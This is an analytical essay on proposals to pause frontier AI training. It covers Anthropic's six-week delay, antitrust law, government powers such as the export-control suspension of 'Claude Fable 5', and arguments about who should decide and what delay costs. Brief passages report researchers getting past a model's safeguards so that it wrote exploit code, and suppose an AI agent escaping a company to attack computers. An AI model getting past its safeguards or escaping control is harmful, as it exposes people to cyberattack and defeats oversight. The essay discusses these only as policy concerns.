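Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Freedom Bunker reports that no particular incident caused the training delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by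 January.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is only about a quarter of the pause FLI requested in 2023, and a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger. Delaying pretraining also does not stop post-training, which has produced a growing share of recent progress.

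These steps show that a leading company can delay a training run without waiting for its rivals, but they give nobody else a say in whether it continues. Anthropic chose the January date and will judge whether its progress is satisfactory. It could legally shorten the 14-day wait, and it has already withdrawn a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic also interprets the exception for safety research, which is often hard to separate from work on training.

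Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself, which is what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that waits 90 days alone loses 90 days to its competitors, but it would lose little of its position if they all waited too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so the disadvantage of waiting alone is real.

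### Who benefits from the rules

The AI companies that ask for regulation also have a commercial interest in it. In Freedom Bunker's report, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes a charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November essay. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Le Pogam argues that big AI companies can afford enough lawyers to help write the rules, which will then keep newcomers out.

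The threat to newcomers depends on where the thresholds are set. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model probably wouldn't train above a compute threshold for frontier models, so it would have few new duties. A company trying to catch up with the leaders would need outside tests, risk assessments and room for evaluators, which would cost it a larger share of its revenue than they would cost the leaders. Regulatory capture is therefore a greater risk to would-be competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic than to most AI start-ups.

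Some of Amodei's proposals go against what a company seeking to protect itself would normally want. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he opposes using a federal safety law to prevent states from passing stricter ones, and he says that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness. Large companies often want federal legislation because it would give them one set of rules and fewer lawsuits. Anthropic could still shape the details of regulation in its own favor, since it would have much more technical knowledge than the agency that regulated it.

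Amodei's support for restrictions on China is more convenient for Anthropic. He wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and measures against competitors that copy American models by training on their output without permission. Both would weaken Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* cites the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as accusing Amodei of using technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" to exclude China. The security argument for the controls may still be right, even though Anthropic would benefit commercially.

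Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses how to make AI trustworthy but not how to make the officials who control it trustworthy. That is unfair to Amodei's earlier writing. In June he wanted to limit the government's blocking power to four risks and protect companies from arbitrary decisions, and he devoted a section to preventing governments from abusing AI. He also warned that companies have sometimes become powerful enough to capture the state, citing the East India Company. But he has not shown how an agency could be both powerful enough to stop the leading companies and immune to political pressure.

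In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to an industry policing itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also points to the conflict between calling for a slower pace and raising large sums to build more capable models.

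The evidence fits a company that is worried and also wants to stay ahead. A warning about AI's power can help a company sell shares by suggesting that its product is extremely valuable, but delaying the next model by six weeks just before a share sale is an expensive way to do that, and it gives a rival enough time to take the lead. Karpf's point holds whatever the company's motives, because even a well-meaning company has its own interest in where the limits go. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, so he and Karpf disagree less than the title of Karpf's essay suggests.

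President Trump made nearly the opposite accusation. In WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asks when the leaders of an industry have ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Strong rules that ruined the AI companies would be a poor way to protect them from competition. The rules could still help the leaders if Congress made them weak enough to be cheap for Anthropic and OpenAI to follow but expensive for everyone else.

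### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to slow down together by signing an agreement instead of asking for a law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Amodei probably had this risk in mind in September when he called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

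Courts may not accept safety as a defence for agreements that limit competition. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price for engineering work, arguing that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that anyone who thought competition was harmful in a particular industry should take the argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because competition was dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

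The legal risk varies with what the companies agree to do:

- **Acting alone.** Anthropic can delay its own model without an agreement, so its six-week delay raises no obvious problem under Section 1.
- **Sharing safety methods.** Companies that use the same tests or publish research on monitoring models are still free to compete. This is probably lawful if they don't also exchange information about prices or release plans.
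- **Agreeing on a limit.** A promise not to train beyond a certain capability restricts what each company can offer. This is the riskiest kind of agreement, and OpenAI's proposal could require one if no government adopted the limit.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer pause when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too, and all of them would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The first developer could pause on its own initiative, but the others would be pausing because of an agreement with a competitor, even though their own models might have passed every test.

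A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and a sympathetic administration might say it would not. State governments and private companies could still bring antitrust cases, however. Companies are generally free to lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition, under a 1961 Supreme Court ruling in a dispute between railways and truckers. The employees' letter and Amodei's call for a law therefore carry much less antitrust risk than a private agreement with the same purpose.

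Congress could also exempt safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law. An exemption would be quicker to write than a full system of regulation and would solve the legal problem. But on its own, it would let a few companies decide together how fast AI should advance, and any of them could speed up again without asking anyone else. Congress could avoid this by requiring a public agency to approve each agreement. The agency would need its own criteria and the power to stop a company from leaving early.

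## What governments can already stop, and how they have answered

Amodei wants a law letting an agency block training runs, and Sanders and Casar want a new department. But governments already have some power over AI models and have occasionally used it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models worldwide within hours. Existing powers mostly concern who may use a finished model or what data went into it, and give officials little control over the decision to train one.

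### The European Commission and the market

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

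It is less clear whether these powers cover training. A provider's duties begin with pre-training, so a company that plans to sell a model in Europe should already be managing its risks at that stage. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 93 does not mention halting a training run. The Commission could argue that reducing a systemic risk sometimes requires suspending a run. The company would cite Article 2, and would probably have the stronger case if it had not yet released the model. The Commission's case would be even weaker against a developer that trained in Texas and sold nothing in Europe.

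The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to a pause. Companies that have signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Each company writes its own criteria and judges whether its models meet them. The Commission can check whether a company keeps its commitments, but the developer still decides whether to train a model.

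### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the FLI letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which lets national regulators limit or ban data processing. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people.

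OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. In April the authority published a list of changes it wanted, including a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI made most of the changes and restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. Unlike FLI's proposed pause, the ban came from an authority that could specify exactly what would end it. The authority continued to investigate OpenAI after the service returned.

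One of the objections was about training data, so privacy law can apply before a model reaches the market. In August 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of certain posts but could still train on everything else. To stop a frontier training run this way, a regulator would have to ban training on most of the text on the web. Even then, a company with a valid legal basis for its data could train a model of any capability.

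### American powers over a domestic training run

Congress has passed no law designed to let an official forbid an American company from training a model in the United States. Presidents have often stretched old laws to cover new problems, but the laws they would likely turn to here are poorly suited to the purpose.

The Defense Production Act lets the President put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate scarce materials and facilities for national defence. A President could perhaps use it to direct a data centre's chips to military work, which would leave fewer for training. But a court might well reject its use just to keep chips idle, because the power is meant for deciding who gets scarce goods first. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order to require reports on training runs above $10^{26}$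 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Present law can therefore support a requirement to report training runs, at least while Congress keeps renewing the Act.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual basis for sanctions. The President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and may then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. An American company training a model on American chips doesn't obviously involve a foreign threat or a foreign interest, although some AI companies have foreign shareholders. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds IEEPA a weak basis even for restricting foreigners' access to a model, partly because Congress has barred its use to control "informational materials", which might include a model and what it writes.

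Consumer protection law mainly covers products, as the 2023 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) showed, but regulators can also use it to have a trained model deleted. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' photos without proper consent. The remedy depended on how the company got the data, so it would not have applied to a more dangerous model trained on lawfully acquired data.

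A President could also claim an inherent power to act in an emergency. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), after President Truman, without authority from Congress, seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The remaining option is export controls, which the Trump administration has used against an AI model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

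Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

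The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

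The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce often sends such letters about sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other department had to approve Lutnick's letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

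The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under that reading, Anthropic would have needed an export licence to let a British civilian use Fable 5.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. The rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export to that person's country, but a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay on the company's servers. The department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that a rival could obtain the technology indirectly by training its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers.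 But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in America a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein finds the authority more plausible, at least for some purposes, because the weights are clearly technology and an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might be too. He doubts that this justifies a ban on all foreign use. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an unprecedented use of export law. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

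Even on the broadest reading, Anthropic could have kept training its next model under the letter, as long as no foreign national saw the weights. That restriction could still hinder the work, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warns that it might exclude the people needed to fix the fault. A government could use such rules to slow and complicate a training run, but the company could finish it with American citizens and permanent residents.

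Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The first letter had not described what Anthropic needed to do, so the conditions were set through negotiation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes them as what Anthropic had to accept to get back online.

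Supporters of a pause can take some encouragement from this, because a government that had doubted the need for AI regulation removed a leading product worldwide in one evening. But one cabinet member did it by private letter, on disputed evidence and without a published standard. Anthropic, which had called for a power to block dangerous releases only days before, complained that this use of power was neither transparent nor fair. Several members of Congress from both parties also questioned the department's approach.

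### A voluntary order with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that appeared to rule out such measures. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose.

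A developer that declines does not violate the order, which sets no standard that a model must meet before release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for "the development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Section 3(c) does not cancel powers under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still require an export licence ten days later.

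The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates substantial new institutions. Kessler spoke more bluntly in July, telling Congress that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer ignores the order's voluntary route, according to S&P Global. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI could have refused, but that would have been risky after what had just happened to Anthropic.

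This arrangement gives officials much of the influence over releases that a licensing system would, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute would normally provide. It does not delay training. A developer may consult the NSA about a model in development but can keep training it while waiting for an answer.

### Washington's refusal and the White House Accord

Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slower pace within two days. He called efforts to make his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and prefers as little regulation as possible. She also found Congress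 divided and inactive. The suspension of Fable 5 can be reconciled with Trump's view because the government presented it as a way to keep a dangerous capability from foreigners.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The one-page accord has no legal force and gives no official the power to stop a model, though Trump called it morally binding. EdexLive's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence* reports that each company promises to maintain internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems.

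The following week Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will carry out its controls
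- by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards they are to check. An auditor could still find something alarming, but would report it to a company that is free to continue.

The accord might become stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering binding regulation based on it. The administration could write some of the promises into government contracts, but it would need a statute to impose a general duty on AI companies. Trump has shown no interest in submitting to international rules. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US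 opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He also told the other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful management.

### China and Britain

China's government has not accepted a pause either, although it says it wants international rules. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. It objected mainly to his call to keep advanced chips from China, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xi Jinping has proposed a global framework built around developing countries, according to KPBS. An American proposal that combines a slower pace with tighter export controls would require China to accept a permanent disadvantage, so Beijing's reaction to it is weak evidence of how China would answer an offer of equal limits.

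Chinese officials already have more control over domestic AI releases than American officials do. Rules in force since August 2023 require many chatbot providers to pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public. Because the rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, they too leave training largely unregulated.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Official talks on AI had resumed in May after a gap since 2024. The channel would be useful if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise suspect a deliberate attack. But the two governments did not agree to limit training.

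In July 2024 Britain's new government said it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it introduced no such bill in the following year. When Fable 5 was suspended, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the suspension had affected British customers and showed the importance of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). He pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips and did not dwell on whether the model had been dangerous. A country that depends on American models has reason to worry about who can switch them off. Buying its own chips may be a sensible response, but it adds to the world's capacity for training.

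### What each proposal would need

| Proposal | Could start under present law | Needs a statute | Needs a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's 2023 letter | A pause by each company on its own | A moratorium imposed by a government | Only to bind other countries |
| PauseAI | Campaigning and negotiation | National laws to carry out the agency's decisions | The agency and its power to approve runs |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Research on safety and surveys of opinion | A national prohibition | A worldwide prohibition |
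| MIRI's agreement | Hotlines, talks and controls on exporting chips | Limits on domestic training, chips and research | Joint limits and inspections |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Voluntary tests by government institutes | A duty to stop after a bad result | Shared rules between countries |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Diplomacy | The pause, the ban and the department | Only to bind other countries |
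| Employees' letter | Government research on ways to slow down | Possibly none at this stage | None until governments want to use them |
| Amodei's plan | Outside evaluators and a company's own waiting period | The power to block training | A binding limit shared with China |
| OpenAI's movable limit | A limit that one company sets for itself | A limit that binds every company | Only to bind other countries |

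Even if the United States joined a treaty to pause AI, Congress would probably still have to pass legislation before officials could punish a company for training a forbidden model. The President needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The President can make some international agreements without the Senate, but such an agreement cannot by itself create a new crime.

A country could pass its own law without waiting for others, though the others might continue developing more capable models. Congress would not need to create a new department right away. It could require developers to report planned training runs above a threshold and give an existing official the power to refuse permission. The official would apply published criteria, and developers could appeal to a court. Such a law would be far narrower than the Sanders and Casar bill, but it would cover training,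 which the Fable 5 letter could not.

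## Arguments for and against giving the decision to states

A legislature could give an official the power to refuse a training run, but should it? Most pause proposals rely on some version of the same argument, though few of them state it in full:

1. A frontier training run may impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Competition keeps a developer from stopping alone, even if it wants to.
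3. Only a state can bind every developer and also answer to the people affected.

The conclusion is that states should decide whether developers may build more capable models. This concerns only who decides, so someone could accept it and still want the state to approve every training run.

### Imposing a risk on other people

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Driving through a town, for example, slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian there will die. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks what makes such a risk acceptable.

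Professional risk analysts usually accept an activity if its total benefits outweigh its total risks, with each harm weighted by its probability. Hansson tests this method on a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only available repairer, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after fixing the leak, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so by this method the manager should send in the repairer. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sending in the repairer would be unfair to that person. The method also allows one person's profit to offset another person's danger.

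Requiring everyone's consent has the opposite problem. Any resident could stop all the traffic in town, and the drivers could stop that resident from heating a house with coal.

Hansson instead starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what can override it. He proposes that exposing a person to risk is acceptable only if it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving passes this test for most people because they endanger each other about equally and all benefit from being able to travel. A society in which one class does all the dangerous work for very little reward fails it.

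Frontier training does poorly on this test. A few companies expose eight billion people to a risk that those people cannot impose in return. The companies' shareholders stand to gain far more than a farmer in Malawi who has never used a model, but extinction would kill them all. A developer might reply that everyone will eventually benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods, but Hansson's rule would require some arrangement to make that happen. Amodei has suggested taxing the relevant companies to pay for long-term income support, though he was writing mainly about American policy.

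The premise is only that a training run *may* impose a grave risk, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Hansson argues that policymakers should not ignore early signs of danger just because the evidence falls short of scientific proof. The precautionary principle in European law similarly allows action against a danger that scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect but cannot yet establish, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Frontier runs probably meet that standard, but the case is much weaker for the small runs that some treaty drafts would also restrict.

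If the first premise is right, developers owe a justification to the people they expose to risk, and should not be the only judges of whether it is good enough.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

The best evidence for the second premise is that, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

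Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
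- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

This policy leaves out the case of a close competitor with weak safeguards, where a pause might matter most. If two equally advanced companies both adopted it and neither trusted the other's safeguards, neither would have to stop.

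Anthropic admits that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so the policy change is evidence only of what the company expected competition to do. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also gives other reasons: it was often unclear whether a model had passed a capability threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report that found the highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company is basically giving up on hard commitments. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in dropping its promise, so its account of whether it had to is not neutral.

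The premise is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work later in 2026 without waiting for a law. Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the leading developer can use up its lead by taking extra precautions, but that any lead is now a few months at most. Competition therefore makes a long pause by one company unlikely but does not rule out a short one, which would not be enough if making the next models safe takes years.

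### Why the decision-maker might be a state

The first two premises support an outside judge and a limit that applies to everyone. They do not show that the judge must be a state, since other bodies could do part of the job.

| Who decides | Whom they can bind | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Itself | Its owners and board |
| Developers acting together | Those that join, until they leave | Their owners and boards |
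| The makers of advanced chips | Nearly everyone who needs new chips | Their owners and boards |
| A national government | Everyone in its territory | Its citizens, at best |
| A treaty body | Developers in member countries | Member governments |

Whoever decides needs more than the power to enforce a limit. Nvidia and TSMC could refuse to supply anyone who exceeded one, and might restrain more developers than Congress could. But they would answer to their shareholders, most of whom have no more right to decide than Anthropic's shareholders do. An assembly of randomly chosen people from every country would represent the people at risk better than any government does, but no company would have to obey it.

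Anthropic says in its policy that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. National regulation is one way to do this. In the short run, Anthropic suggests, standards organisations and auditors could do it through voluntary schemes. But the least careful companies could stay out, so voluntary schemes would leave the competition problem unsolved.

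The third premise should therefore be weakened to the claim that states are the only existing bodies that can both compel developers and answer, to some extent, to the people affected. Opponents can reply that states do both badly.

### What officials know

Even Amodei, who now wants binding rules, sees two reasons to doubt regulators. They often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. They also face the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. An official who refuses a training run has to guess both what harm the model would have done and what medicines and businesses it would have made possible. If the refusal is a mistake, nobody sees those benefits, so the mistake is hard to discover.

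Developers know far more about their own models than states do, but they often can't tell how dangerous a model is either. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that their risks are low. But passing these tests does not show that the risks are high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

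If a developer cannot tell whether its model is dangerous, its expertise is a weak reason to let it decide. A government can narrow the gap in knowledge between itself and developers by requiring them to share what they know and by hiring independent testers. It can also put the burden of proof on the developer, which has most of the information.

Governments are slower than companies to correct their mistakes. Anthropic revised its new policy three times in less than eight weeks in April and May 2026, while amending a statute can take years. Bostrom warns that a badly designed rule could produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing risk. Congress could let an agency set the technical details instead of writing them into the law, but this would give officials more discretion that they could abuse.

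### Power over computing

An agency that can stop training runs could use that power to punish a company that criticised the President or to help one that donated to his campaign. This danger is separate from capture by the industry. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed how much discretion one official can have.

A more serious danger is that a government might stop private developers while continuing its own work. Bostrom points out that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI from the civilian sector into the military. He expects this could lead to more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup carried out with AI. Amodei writes that an abusive government could use powerful AI to have drones carry out illegal orders that soldiers might refuse, or to work out the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available data.

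Legislators can deal with ordinary favouritism through standard safeguards, such as requiring published criteria and written reasons, letting developers appeal to a court, and making the law expire unless they renew it. They can also give an agency the power to refuse training runs but not to take over data centres or order companies to build particular models.

These safeguards would do little about a secret military programme, because courts and voters might never hear of it. Governments will also want to exempt such programmes. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An international agreement with inspectors could cover military work too, and Bostrom thinks this might reduce the danger. But he warns that enforcing such an agreement worldwide might eventually lead to some form of global totalitarianism.

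Leaving the decision to developers is similarly dangerous, since the first company to control a superintelligence might become more powerful than most governments. Where courts are independent and elections are fair, the public probably has a better chance of restraining its government than of restraining such a company. In a dictatorship, control over this decision would give more power to a government that is already unchecked.

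### States in a race of their own

Governments face much the same competitive pressure as companies. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. President Trump rejected a slower pace on the grounds that China might overtake the United States, and companies make the same argument about their competitors. A government might even push developers to go faster than they want to.

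Governments have some advantages over companies in escaping the problem. An American law could immediately end the race between American developers, leaving far fewer parties to negotiate with. Governments can also sign treaties and send inspectors, whereas companies that agreed to a common limit might face antitrust suits. Bostrom is sceptical of long pauses, but thinks a short one might be possible if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

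He also warns that countries might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict. Without an agreement, a country that stops alone must either lose its lead or resume development. A single state therefore cannot bind every developer. The third premise is true only of states acting together, at least for the most capable models.

### People without a vote

Even a perfectly democratic American decision would give no say to about 96% of the people at risk. Under Hansson's rule, somebody would have to justify the risk to each of them too.

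This matters less for extinction, because a government that protected its own citizens from a model capable of killing everyone would also protect people in other countries. The interests of Americans and foreigners are more likely to differ over smaller harms. Congress might accept a higher risk of cyberattacks on poorly defended countries for the sake of jobs at home. It might also delay a technology that would save far more lives abroad than in America.

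A treaty can give other governments a say, though MIRI's November 2025 draft would leave the main decisions to the United States and China. A country that allowed training could also share the benefits abroad, which would make the system more equitable even if foreigners still had no vote. The objection that governments do not represent foreigners supports wider international control rather than leaving the decision to developers, who represent foreigners no better.

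### What a year's delay costs

Even a well-informed, honest and representative government could wait too long to allow superintelligence. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 62 million people die each year, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it fails, which has probability $x$, everyone dies at once. Launching then increases average life expectancy when

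$$(1-x)\times1400>40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is one in three.

A pause is a choice between launching now and launching later, so a more useful question is how much safer a year's delay has to make the launch. Suppose that about 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, and that success would immediately prevent all of these deaths. Counting everyone now alive equally, a year's delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by

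$$\frac{60\text{ million}}{8.2\text{ billion}}\approx0.73\text{ percentage points}.$$

To justify a year's delay, safety work in that year has to remove only about 7% of the risk if the risk starts at 10%, but nearly three-quarters of it if the risk starts at 1%. Some of the disagreement about pausing therefore comes from different estimates of the risk.

The result also depends heavily on the other assumptions.

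| Change to the assumptions | Reduction in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| After the delay, the launch still has a 20% chance of killing everyone | 0.59 |
| Success prevents only half of all deaths | 0.37 |
| Success adds 20 years to each life, and we count years instead of lives | 0.24 |
| 2.5% of people die each year, as in Bostrom's models | 2.5 |
| 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 |
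| As in the previous row, but a year's delay adds a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.16 |

The fourth row is based on people having 40 years left to live without superintelligence. The last two are based on the assumption that a delay does not change how many people live in the future unless humanity dies out. Extinction would then end 8.2 billion lives and prevent another 100 billion, so even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a year's wait. But other dangers also matter more, so the figure rises again in the last row.

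Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his paper, but notes that very long delays could be best in his earlier work, which counted them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Governments answer mainly to living voters, so they might not wait long enough if future generations count.

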